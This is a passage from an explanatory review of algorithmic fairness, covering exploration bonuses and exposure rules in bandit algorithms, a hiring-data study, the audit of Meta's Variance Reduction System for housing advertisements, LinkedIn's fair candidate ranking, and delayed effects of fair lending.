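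Each rule is right half the time for each group. But a learner that keeps one record for both groups learns the correct rule during group A's visits, then applies it to group B just after the rule has stopped working. Group B therefore has a higher error rate than group A, and the difference can be made almost arbitrarily large. Keeping a separate record for each group prevents this.

The law may rule out the remedy proposed by Blum and colleagues, which uses group membership for every decision. They point out that companies often cannot use this information in decisions such as hiring. The primal-dual method can be less intrusive because it needs group membership to calculate the penalty during training, but the finished model does not have to receive it as an input. Some countries' laws may not accept this distinction.

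A service could also collect group data from a sample of volunteers. If the service selects about 30 percent of people, a sample of 1,000 from each group measures the gap to within about 4 percentage points, which is too imprecise to check a tolerance of 5 points. With 10,000 from each group, the margin is 1.3 points. Guessing people's groups from names or postcodes avoids having to ask them, but tends to make the gap look smaller. If the guesses are wrong for a random 10 percent of each of two equal groups, the measured gap will be 80 percent of the true one. A gap of 6 points would then be measured as 4.8 and pass.

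Even with good group data, designers must choose which groups to include. Eaton and colleagues note that separate limits for each race and each sex do not protect, say, Black women, and that d overlapping groupings produce 2^d intersections. They set up a game in which a "regulator" repeatedly puts more weight on the group that is doing worst, and the learner responds. They mainly aim to raise the reward of the worst-off group rather than equalise rewards, so the learner never has to make one group worse off just to match another.

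*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar aim, a single model that predicts nearly as well for every group as the best available rule for that group. Adding groups only slightly increases the model's extra error relative to those rules, because that error grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. The size of each group matters much more. In general, the extra error shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the group, though it can shrink much faster when the best rule for the group is clearly better than the alternatives. For example, ten yes-or-no traits divide a million people into 1,024 intersections, which have fewer than 1,000 people each on average. The slower rate then gives an extra error of about 0.03 for a typical intersection, compared with 0.001 for the whole population.

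## Giving uncertain and little-seen options a chance

A system usually has the least data about small groups, and if it always picks the options that look best so far, it won't deliberately collect more. One remedy is to favour uncertain options until the system has learned more about them. Another is to guarantee options some exposure even when they don't look best.

### The upper confidence bound rule

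Suppose a firm has one interview left and two applicants, each with a predicted 30 percent chance of getting the job. The prediction for Ravi rests on 400 earlier interviews with similar people, of whom the firm hired 120. The prediction for Tara rests on only 20 such interviews, which led to six hires. A system that only exploits its current predictions would rate the two applicants equally.

The upper confidence bound rule instead ranks people by the top of the range in which their true chance probably lies:

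score = predicted chance + 1.96 × standard error

The standard error measures how far off a prediction is likely to be by chance. Here it is 2.3 percentage points for Ravi and 10.2 for Tara, so their scores are 34.5 and 50.1 percent, and Tara gets the interview.

Her advantage lasts only while the firm is uncertain about people like her. If the firm interviews 20 more people like Tara and hires two, its record for them becomes eight hires in 40 interviews. Her score falls to 32.4 percent, below Ravi's.

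Exploration can correct a mistake that comes from too little data, but not one that comes from a large, biased record. In the earlier example, the employer's estimate for group B stayed at 45 percent because it never hired anyone from that group. If the estimate came from 50 people, its upper bound would be 59 percent, which is above the employer's 50 percent threshold, so the rule would lead the employer to hire from B. If it came from 10,000 prejudiced decisions, the upper bound would be only 46 percent, and the employer would still hire nobody from B.

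### A test on 88,666 job applications

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested the rule on the records of an unnamed Fortune 500 company. Between January 2016 and April 2019, the company received 88,666 applications for jobs in the United States in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Its recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants after reading their applications, and the company hired about 10 percent of those it interviewed.

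The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. The first used ordinary supervised learning, which predicts an outcome from past examples. Li and colleagues trained it on the 2,617 people the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the firm would hire someone it interviewed. Its accuracy was modest: it ranked an interviewee who was hired above one who was not 64 percent of the time.

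The second algorithm started with the same predictions but added an exploration bonus:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × distinctiveness

Distinctiveness measures how far an applicant's characteristics are from the average in the training data. A difference in a characteristic counts for more if that characteristic varies little in the data. Both algorithms could use race, ethnicity and gender.

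Each algorithm then chose from the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018 onwards, selecting the same number each month as the firm had interviewed. After every 100 applications, the researchers added new outcomes to the training data and refitted the models.

| | All applicants | Firm's recruiters | Supervised learning | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
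| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated hires per 100 interviews | | 10 | 32 | 27 |

Supervised learning more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants, even though the model kept learning from new outcomes. The exploring algorithm more than doubled that share without any instruction to increase diversity. The bonuses it gave Black and Hispanic applicants were only slightly larger on average, but because only about one in 18 applicants got an interview, even a small difference could move many people over the cut-off.

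### Estimating the missing outcomes

The demographic figures are counts, but the hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates. Nobody knows whether the firm would have hired the people it never interviewed, a problem known as selective labels. Li and colleagues addressed it in three ways.

The researchers used applicants the firm had interviewed, whose outcomes they knew. They built a model of the recruiters' preferences and compared the half of these applicants it ranked highest with the half each algorithm ranked highest. Among applicants whom only the exploring algorithm put in its top half, the firm had hired 17 percent, compared with 6 percent of those whom only the recruiter model put there. This comparison could be unfair to recruiters, because their main contribution may have been to reject very weak applicants before the interview stage.

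The second method, which produced the hiring rates in the table, uses interviewed applicants to represent similar people who were not interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 people with a certain kind of résumé and the algorithm would have interviewed them all, each known outcome counts 20 times. This works only if recruiters did not use information missing from the data to pick the best applicants of each kind. Recruiters never met applicants at this stage and generally saw no cover letters, but they could see which university each person attended, while the researchers' model used only broader categories.

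Li and colleagues' third method relied on the firm assigning applications to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others, but the people they interviewed were no less likely to be hired than those interviewed by strict recruiters. This suggests that the strict recruiters weren't spotting hidden weaknesses, which supports the second method.

The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The firm hired an estimated 8.5 percent of those the exploring algorithm scored high and 6.3 percent of those it scored low, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two methods give stronger evidence that the algorithms chose better than the recruiters did.

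The exploring algorithm's estimated rate was five points below that of supervised learning, possibly because of the exploration. However, Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two rates when they followed them over time.

### Hiding race and gender, or setting quotas

Li and colleagues also ran the exploring algorithm without information on applicants' race, ethnicity or gender. The share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' 9.4 percent, and the estimated hiring rate dropped slightly.

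Hiding race from the algorithm raised the Asian share from 43 to 63 percent. When the algorithm could see race, being Asian made applicants less distinctive, because most applicants were Asian. Without that information, their less common schools and work histories gave them larger bonuses. Hiding a trait therefore affects who looks unusual as well as whose predicted chances are high.

Li and colleagues then gave the supervised model a quota, requiring its choices to match the racial mix of the applicants. Its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 percent, no better than the recruiters'. The researchers attribute the drop to the quota's rigidity. Because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, the model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic person per batch, however many strong candidates there were.

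This explanation seems incomplete. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 19 percent of the quota model's choices. Even if the firm had hired none of them, the overall rate would have fallen only from 32 to 26 percent, unless the quota also led to worse choices among everyone else. The result is a reason to avoid this particular quota, but a quota that covered several months might do much better.

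### Limits of testing on past data

Neither algorithm chose who got an interview, so each could learn only from applicants whom both it and the firm's recruiters had selected. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that picks 50 theatre graduates when the firm had interviewed only five of them. With five outcomes to learn from, the algorithm stays more uncertain about theatre graduates than it would in live use, and so keeps giving them large bonuses. The 24.3 percent figure may therefore overstate how strongly a live system would favour unusual applicants after running for a while.

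The researchers saw no sign that either algorithm learned much during the 16 months, and the share of Black and Hispanic applicants chosen by the exploring algorithm did not decline. To study learning directly, they simulated a steady rise in Black applicants' chances of being hired, until the firm would hire all of them. The exploring algorithm responded much sooner than the supervised learning algorithm, which had selected too few Black applicants for interviews to detect the change quickly. When the researchers simulated a fall in minority applicants' chances, the exploring algorithm sharply cut the number it selected, so exploration gives a group a chance to prove itself but doesn't guarantee it a lasting share of those selected.

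Li and colleagues measured applicants' quality by whether the firm hired them, so any prejudice among its interviewers remains in the results. They had job performance ratings for only a few hundred employees. Employees whom the recruiter model scored highly were, if anything, less likely to get top ratings, while the algorithms' scores had weak or positive links with ratings. This is reassuring, but managers' ratings can be prejudiced too.

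### A minimum share for each option

Exploration bonuses fade, so researchers have also designed bandit algorithms that limit how unequal exposure can be. To compare them, suppose a website shows each visitor one of three electricians. When shown Dana, 10 percent of visitors click, compared with 9 percent for Eli and 5 percent for Femi. An ordinary bandit algorithm will learn these rates and eventually show Dana to almost every visitor.

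The simplest protection is a minimum share. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, require that after t rounds

number of times shown ≥ minimum share × t

rounded down to a whole number. If each electrician's minimum is 20 percent, each must have had at least 200 showings after 1,000 visits. The algorithm first shows any option that is due a turn, starting with the one furthest behind. When none is due, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses. The minimum holds after every round, so a service can't neglect Femi for a year and catch up later. Patil and colleagues suggest using the rule to guarantee men and women a certain fraction of an advertisement's showings.

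The algorithm's regret eventually stops growing when measured against the best policy that respects the same minimums. It keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds when measured against always showing the best option, because the service must keep showing options that have proved worse. In one of the team's test cases, ten options had success rates from 80 percent down to 70 percent, each with a 5 percent minimum. Over a million rounds, the minimums alone reduced successes by 27,000 from a possible 800,000, or 3.4 percent.

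### Never favouring a worse option

In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed a merit-based rule under which an algorithm may give one option a higher chance of selection than another only if the first option's true expected reward is higher. The rule must hold, with high probability, in every round, including the early rounds when the algorithm has very little data.

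Always choosing the best option satisfies this requirement, so the requirement reduces performance only because the algorithm doesn't know which option is best. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each option and gives two options equal chances while their intervals overlap. Suppose the intervals are 8 to 12 percent for Dana, 6.5 to 11.5 for Eli and 3 to 7 for Femi. Dana is clearly better than Femi, but Dana's interval overlaps Eli's and Eli's overlaps Femi's, so the algorithm must give all three the same chance.

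These chains can last a long time. With the intervals that Joseph and colleagues use, set to a 5 percent risk of error, the website would have to show Dana and Eli about 650,000 times each before it could favour Dana. It would lose about 6,500 clicks in that time.

For k options over T rounds, Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, which obeys the rule, has a regret bound of about √(k³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best possible bound without the rule is about √(kT). With ten options and a million rounds, the bounds are roughly 32,000 and 3,200. They also proved that any algorithm obeying the rule may need about k³ rounds before it does much better than choosing at random, while ordinary algorithms need about k. An algorithm obeying the rule can need far more rounds when it also has to learn how people's features predict success. If a borrower repays only when they meet every condition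 on an unknown list, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

In a follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), the team measured how often an ordinary algorithm breaks the rule. They simulated 10,000 rounds with ten applicants each, using an upper confidence bound algorithm. Nearly 400 of the 100,000 applicants lost out to someone worse in the same round. Joseph and colleagues argue that tolerating even a small fraction of unfair decisions could permit discrimination against an equally small group.

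### Exposure in proportion to merit

Once the algorithm is sure that Dana is best, the rule proposed by Joseph and colleagues lets it stop showing Eli altogether. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, object to this winner-takes-all result. They also object to minimum shares, because these ignore merit. Their own rule is fairness of exposure in proportion to merit:

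chance of showing an option = its merit ÷ total merit of all options

The service decides how to turn a click rate into merit. If merit is simply the click rate, Dana gets 41.7 percent of showings, Eli 37.5 percent and Femi 20.8 percent. Wang and colleagues' experiments instead use an exponential function, e^(c × click rate), where a larger c makes small differences in click rate matter more. With c = 10, the shares are 40, 36 and 24 percent. With c = 100, they are 73, 27 and 0.5 percent. Much of the moral judgement therefore lies in choosing c, which the click data can't settle.

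The algorithm has to estimate merit, so Wang and colleagues track two kinds of regret relative to the ideal fair policy. Reward regret is the total shortfall in reward, and fairness regret is the total difference in the chances of showing each option. For k options and T rounds, both are of order √(kT), which is about 1,700 for three options and a million rounds, or 0.002 per round. The fairness guarantee requires that no option's merit is close to zero and that a small change in click rate doesn't change merit sharply.

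As with other fairness limits, regret does not count the clicks permanently lost to the rule itself. When shares are proportional to click rates, this loss is about 14 clicks per 1,000 showings compared with showing only Dana.

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated problem with 14 options, based on a yeast dataset. After two million rounds, ordinary bandit algorithms gave almost all the exposure to one option, although another was only slightly worse. The fair algorithms came close to the intended shares of exposure. When the team used a linear model that fitted the data imperfectly, fairness regret no longer seemed to level off, so the guarantee depends on a reasonable model.

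### Correcting a ranking as a gap appears

A controller can push exposure towards a target without changing the model that predicts clicks. It works like a thermostat, measuring the gap between actual and intended exposure and pushing harder as the gap grows. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, developed this approach for rankings that learn from clicks. A simple version would score each item as

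score = predicted click rate + strength × showings owed

Suppose the website drops Femi and sets target shares of showings for Dana and Eli in proportion to their click rates, so that Eli's target is 47.4 percent. Dana has the higher click rate and appears first. Each time Dana appears, Eli falls another 0.474 of a showing behind the target. After five rounds the shortfall is 2.37 showings. With a strength of 0.005, this raises Eli's score to 0.102, above Dana's 0.100, so Eli appears next. From then on the two roughly take turns.

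Eli is always fewer than 2.5 showings short of the target. After 1,000 rounds, Eli's share is less than 0.25 percentage points below the target, and the gap keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Meeting the target brings about five fewer clicks per 1,000 showings than always showing Dana.

The controller resembles the primal-dual method, but it adjusts scores at display time, so the correction can start before the next retraining. Neither method can detect prejudice in the clicks used to set its target.

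### How the rules differ

The table applies the rules to all three electricians. A controller could aim for any of these divisions.

| Rule | Dana | Eli | Femi | Clicks per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit, after learning | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Minimum share of 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 88 |
| Never favour a worse option, while all intervals overlap | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 80 |
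| Never favour a worse option, after learning | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| In proportion to click rate | 41.7% | 37.5% | 20.8% | 86 |

Eli, who is almost as good as Dana, does best under the proportional rule. Under the minimum-share rule, Eli does no better than Femi, and under the rule against favouring a worse option, Eli ends up with nothing.

If Eli is as good as Dana but gets fewer clicks because some customers are prejudiced, the rule against favouring a worse option excludes Eli entirely over a one-point difference in clicks. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes an accurate measure of quality and does not guarantee that biased data will be corrected. The proportional rule does much less damage, giving Eli 37.5 percent instead of the 40 percent Eli would get if click rates were equal. A minimum share doesn't depend on clicks, but it would protect Femi just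 as much if Femi did poor work.

For a service that learns from users, the proportional rule with a gentle merit function seems the best starting point, because it limits how much a small error or prejudice can affect exposure. It is less suitable where a poor choice does serious harm, as when someone is choosing a surgeon.

### Manipulated feedback

In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) study what happens when people try to distort the feedback on platforms that choose, for example, which creator's video to show a viewer. They require the rule against favouring a worse option to hold for every possible kind of viewer in every round. When rewards depend linearly on viewers' features, this raises the best achievable regret over T rounds from order log T to order log² T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is an increase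 from about 14 to about 190.

They also found that a small amount of manipulation can cause lasting unfairness without noticeably increasing regret. If two creators are equally good and one buys some fake views early on, the algorithm may favour that creator for a long time. The platform loses nothing, because viewers like both equally, so a team that monitors only engagement would not notice the unfairness.

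Zhang and Wang's remedy is to explore more and require stronger evidence before favouring anyone. Regret over T rounds is then of order log² T + C, where C is the total amount of manipulation. This works against an occasional cheat, but a platform has to anticipate how much manipulation there will be. It would not help much against ordinary prejudice, which can affect ratings in every round, because C would then grow as fast as T and the bound would guarantee very little.

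### Who bears the cost of exploration

Regret measures the total loss but not how it is divided among people. In the hiring test, some of the loss would fall on employees who conduct extra unsuccessful interviews, and some on applicants who would otherwise have got those interviews. The exploring algorithm gave Asian applicants 43 percent of interviews, while the firm's recruiters gave them 57 percent.

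Joseph and colleagues ran a second simulation to see which group an upper confidence bound algorithm treats worse. Between 80 and 95 percent of applicants came from a majority group whose two features always matched. In the minority group, the features varied independently, and only the first affected quality. Over the first 25 rounds, majority applicants were significantly more likely to lose out to a weaker applicant, because the algorithm was less certain about minority applicants and added larger bonuses to their scores.

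Some people may welcome that result, but the bonus depends on how unusual someone is in the data, not on whether they are disadvantaged. Joseph and colleagues point out that a group that has historically faced discrimination can be the majority in a dataset, as in criminal sentencing. The same algorithm would then put more of the burden on that group.

In 2018, Manish Raghavan, Aleksandrs Slivkins, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Zhiwei Steven Wu described exploration as a burden on the current user for the sake of future users. They also showed that the presence of one group of users can make a learning system worse for another, and that no algorithm can avoid this in every case.

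Deliberate exploration may be unnecessary if people's characteristics vary enough. Zhang and Wang cite a 2021 result by Bastani and colleagues that, under this condition, an algorithm that always picks the option that currently looks best can learn at the best possible rate, because the variety leads it to try every option. This wouldn't help in the earlier example of the employer who gave everyone in group B the same low estimate.

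Another response is to pay decision-makers to try unfamiliar options. A loan officer judged on this month's results has little reason to lend to an unfamiliar applicant, even if the bank would benefit later. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) studies subsidies that lead such short-sighted decision-makers to choose fairly, and what the subsidies cost in total. The organisation that wants fair decisions pays for them. The subsidy covers the decision-maker's expected loss, but a borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan would need separate protection.

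## What constraints did in running services and over time

The best-documented fairness constraint in a running service is Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts who sees housing advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. An outside test found that it narrowed racial gaps, but that advertisements reached fewer people for the same money. LinkedIn tested a constraint on its candidate searches and saw no loss of business. Both tests were short, and measured who appeared in search results or who saw an advertisement. Evidence on how such constraints affect people over years comes almost entirely from mathematical models and simulations.

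### How Meta measures the gap

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case at the same time. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on traits such as race and sex to choose who would see housing advertisements, according to the department's summary. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid $115,054, the largest penalty the act then allowed, and agreed to build the VRS. Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit advertisements.

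The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with the people who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system calculates two figures for each group:

eligible ratio = showings of all advertisements to eligible members of the group ÷ showings of all advertisements to the whole eligible audience

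delivery ratio = showings of this advertisement to the group ÷ all showings of this advertisement

The settlement calls the gap between them "variance", though it is not the variance of statistics textbooks:

variance = ½ × |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, added up over the groups

Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50 percent, but men receive 40 percent of the showings and women 60 percent. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10 percent of the showings would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

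This is close to demographic parity, so prejudice in users' clicks cannot hide a gap. But the eligible ratio counts showings rather than people. If an audience contains 100 men who each saw 300 advertisements last month and 100 women who each saw 200, the men's eligible ratio is 60 percent, and an advertisement that gives men 60 percent of its showings has no gap. The reason for counting this way is that people who spend more time on Facebook have more slots to fill. However, it makes the target depend on Meta's past delivery, so the target gives fewer housing advertisements to a group that has seen fewer advertisements in general.

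Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and sorts people into Black, Hispanic, white and other.

### How the system changes the auction

The VRS adjusts the bid without changing Meta's click predictions. When an advertisement reaches too few people from one group, a multiplier raises the bid for users likely to narrow the gap or lowers it for users likely to widen it.

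In the earlier example, the garage's job advertisement won Ben's slot with a total value of 0.07 but lost Anna's with 0.05, against a rival worth 0.06. A multiplier of 1.3 would raise the $2 bid for Anna to $2.60 and the total value to 0.062, enough to win. A multiplier of 0.8 on Ben's bid would also narrow the gap, but it would do so by cutting his total value to 0.058, so neither of them would see the advertisement.

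A machine-learning model sets the direction of each adjustment. Its inputs are the latest measurement of the gap and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. Like the exposure controller described earlier, it corrects the outcome while the advertisement is running. Advertisers do not learn the multiplier or what it cost them.

### The coverage targets

The agreement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose gap is within 5 or 10 percent, and the targets rose in stages. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the department approved it. The table combines figures from Guidehouse's first and fifth reviews, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024), and covers advertisements with more than 1,000 showings.

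| Gap | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Although Meta beat every target, about one housing advertisement in seven still had a racial gap above 10 percent by mid-2024. Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but it used totals that Meta had supplied.

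Meta adds random noise to its race figures so that nobody can use them to identify individuals. Guidehouse tested the effect on invented data in 2023. The noise raised the average measured gap from 5.0 to 6.7 percent and cut the share of advertisements with a measured gap within 5 percent from 54 to 33 percent. On average, the noise probably makes Meta's record look worse than it is. It also makes the figure for any single advertisement unreliable; in one case, the measured gap ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent over 30 runs on identical showings.

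Coverage alone can't show how much the system achieved, because some advertisements would have had small gaps anyway.

### The same advertisement with and without the system

Meta applies the VRS to any advertisement that the advertiser labels as housing, so Imana and colleagues could switch it on and off from outside by running identical advertisements with and without the label. Real housing advertisements must carry the label, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. They expected Facebook to show the hair product mostly to Black women and golf mostly to white men.

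Each advertisement had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The researchers uploaded lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They gave the two versions of an advertisement separate lists, because otherwise the versions would have bid against each other. They ran each of the six advertisements three times for race and three times for sex, which made 36 pairs.

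Without the system, the racial gap exceeded 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With it, the gap was below 10 percent in every pair and below 5 percent in 15. The sex gap left much less room for improvement, since it was below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the system.

These gaps depend on an estimate. Meta doesn't publish eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues used the average audience of the advertisements that ran under the VRS, which was 42 percent Black and 55 percent female. This is partly circular because it judges the system against its own output. The test gives strong evidence that the VRS delivers very different advertisements to similar audiences, but weaker evidence that this audience is the right one. The hair product is a helpful check because measuring the change in its audience requires no estimate. That audience was 60 to 65 percent Black without the housing label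 and about 43 to 44 percent with it.

Imana and colleagues also ran the hair advertisement with employment and credit labels. With those labels, its audience was 55 to 60 percent Black and the gap stayed above 10 percent, close to the result with no label. The settlement set no targets for these categories, so Meta may have been applying a looser limit. The test used one advertisement on three audiences, and a real job advertisement might give different results. Still, the Dutch and French rights bodies found Meta's job advertisements discriminatory, and this test is the only outside evidence on whether the American remedy would help with them. It suggests that the remedy helps only slightly.

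### Fewer people for the same money

With advertisers' budgets fixed, the VRS reduced the number of different people each advertisement reached by an average of 9.82 percent, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12.02 percent.

The group that had been seeing less of an advertisement sometimes lost exposure too. Imana and colleagues made six comparisons for the hair product, three by race and three by sex. In four of them, both groups saw the advertisement less under the VRS. In a fifth, it reached substantially fewer people in one group without a matching gain in the other.

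Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making groups more equal by taking from the better-off group without benefiting anyone else. It happens to Ben and Anna when the system lowers Ben's bid. Housing law exists so that people can find homes, and a woman who misses a flat is no better off because a man missed it too, even if, as some people hold, equality has value in itself.

The VRS can also reduce the number of Black people and women who see an advertisement, as it did with the hair product, which Facebook was showing mainly to Black women. It would likewise reduce the number of Black users who saw a housing advertisement if Facebook was showing it mostly to them.

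### What the settlement permits

Imana and colleagues argue that the settlement's terms allow Meta to meet its targets without improving anyone's access to housing. One reason is that the settlement counts how many times an advertisement is shown, so one that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman counts as perfectly balanced. They recommend counting the people who see it instead.

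Another reason is that every advertisement with enough showings counts equally towards the target, whether 1,000 people see it or a million. Meta could therefore meet the target with small advertisements alone. To see how much this might matter, the researchers examined 32,867 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes budgets and audiences. The target for race lets 19 percent of advertisements exceed the 10 percent limit. If these were the largest advertisements, they would account for 78.9 percent of all showings. There is no evidence that Meta chose its exceptions this way, but Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that met the limit and those that didn't.

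The terms also don't forbid levelling down. The simplest fix would be to require that the VRS never reduce an advertisement's total showings. Imana and colleagues suggest this, and also that Meta bear part of the cost.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the same research, adds that the system covers only race and sex, and treats them separately. The complaint had also named religion, disability, national origin and family status. Treating race and sex separately can hide a severe gap. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, all equally active on Facebook. If Facebook shows an advertisement only to Black women and white men, in equal numbers, the people who see it will be half Black and half female, matching the full audience. Both variances will be zero, although no Black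 men or white women see the advertisement.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method to test whether fairness required the higher cost. They divided each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex, and compared their combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

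This shows that the VRS is not the cheapest way to reach a mixed audience. It doesn't show that fairness adds no cost, because the comparison was with the VRS rather than with an unconstrained advertisement. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal audiences. If it costs twice as much to reach a woman as a man, $10 will reach half as many women as men.

Advertisers couldn't easily do this themselves, since Meta doesn't let them target housing advertisements by sex and they seldom know their audience's race. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the estimates it already makes for the VRS. The method would also become awkward with more traits, since four racial categories, two sexes and five age bands would divide $20 into 40 campaigns of 50 cents each.

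Imana and colleagues offer budget-splitting as a comparison, not a finished remedy. One advantage is that an advertiser could see exactly how much money went to each group.

### After June 2026

When the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight was due to run through June 27, 2026. The settlement's orders bound Meta only until then, so unless the parties extended them, Meta has since been free to weaken the VRS or switch it off. The department permanently gave up the claims it had when the agreement took effect in June 2022, but its promise not to bring a new case over the same matters covered only the settlement's term.

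The public record contains little about the later years. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists no court filing after January 2023 on a docket last updated in November 2025. The lack of filings is consistent with a settlement that was working smoothly or one that nobody was watching closely. The Justice Department's summary, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reviews, the last covering the period to August 2024, so its results cover about half of the time the system was under oversight.

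Neither side appears to have announced whether the VRS continued after June. Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (July 29, 2026) still has separate rules for housing, employment and financial campaigns, but those rules concern how advertisers choose an audience, while the VRS works on delivery.

A new federal case seems less likely than it did in 2022. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) accuses the Trump administration of undermining enforcement of the Fair Housing Act. The alliance is a campaign group, but it makes the specific complaint that the Justice Department and the housing department both refused to share discrimination data, for the first time since the annual report began in 1996. Outsiders can still check the VRS with Imana and colleagues' test, which needs only an advertiser's account and $40 for each pair of advertisements.

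### LinkedIn's re-ranked searches

LinkedIn had already added a fairness constraint to a live hiring product without a court order. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company changed the candidate lists that recruiters see.

The method works after the ordinary model has scored everyone who matches a search. It finds the share of women and men among the matching candidates, then builds the list from the top down so that each part of it keeps roughly those shares. If 40 percent of the matching candidates are women, the first k places must include at least 0.4 × k women, rounded down. The list needs one woman by the third place, two by the fifth, three by the eighth and four by the tenth. The highest-scoring remaining candidate takes each place unless a group is about to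 fall below its minimum or has already reached its maximum.

LinkedIn compared the new ranking with the old one in a randomised test on real recruiters. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 percent. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all users of its recruiting product.

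The rise to 95 percent is unsurprising, since the method enforces almost the same thing that the measure counts. The message totals are more informative, because they suggest that the women who moved up the lists were about as useful to recruiters as the men they displaced, or at least that any difference was too small to affect the totals. But the totals can stay level whether or not women receive a larger share of the messages, and the test did not track whether candidates were hired.

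The limit probably hurt LinkedIn less than the VRS hurt advertisers, because a recruiter's page has the same number of places whatever the order, and moving a candidate up reduces predicted fit only slightly. In an ad auction, changing the audience can mean outbidding other companies for people who are more expensive to reach.

LinkedIn's target also depends on the recruiter's search criteria. If a search requires ten years of unbroken experience, and this excludes more women than men, the target share of women falls too. The list can then represent the remaining candidates perfectly even though the criteria narrowed the pool unfairly.

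### Being seen and being chosen

Ranking candidates higher helps them only if employers then choose them. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether this happens, using a version of the method that LinkedIn used. They asked online participants to act as employers and choose from ranked lists based on data about workers on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Fairer rankings generally led participants to choose more of the under-represented candidates, but how much they helped depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles.

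The participants were not hiring anyone, so they may have chosen differently from people spending their own money. The study still tests a step that is missing from LinkedIn's published results. It suggests that better exposure will usually help but won't remove employers' own preferences.

Those preferences matter more when the system keeps learning. Suppose a re-ranked list gives women 40 percent of the views, and recruiters click on 10 percent of the men they view but only 8 percent of equally qualified women. Women then receive about 35 percent of the clicks. A model that learns from those clicks will still pick up the recruiters' prejudice and give women lower scores. Re-ranking corrects only the list, so the gap would return as soon as LinkedIn switched the re-ranking off.

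### When more loans leave a group worse off

A fairness limit can also change the lives of the people it is meant to help, for better or worse. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analysed this mathematically for lending. A borrower who repays gains a higher credit score and a borrower who defaults gets a lower one. In one of their examples, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, so for someone with repayment chance p

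expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above two-thirds. A lender who earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default needs p above 80 percent. People whose p is between these two figures would benefit from a loan that the lender doesn't want to make.

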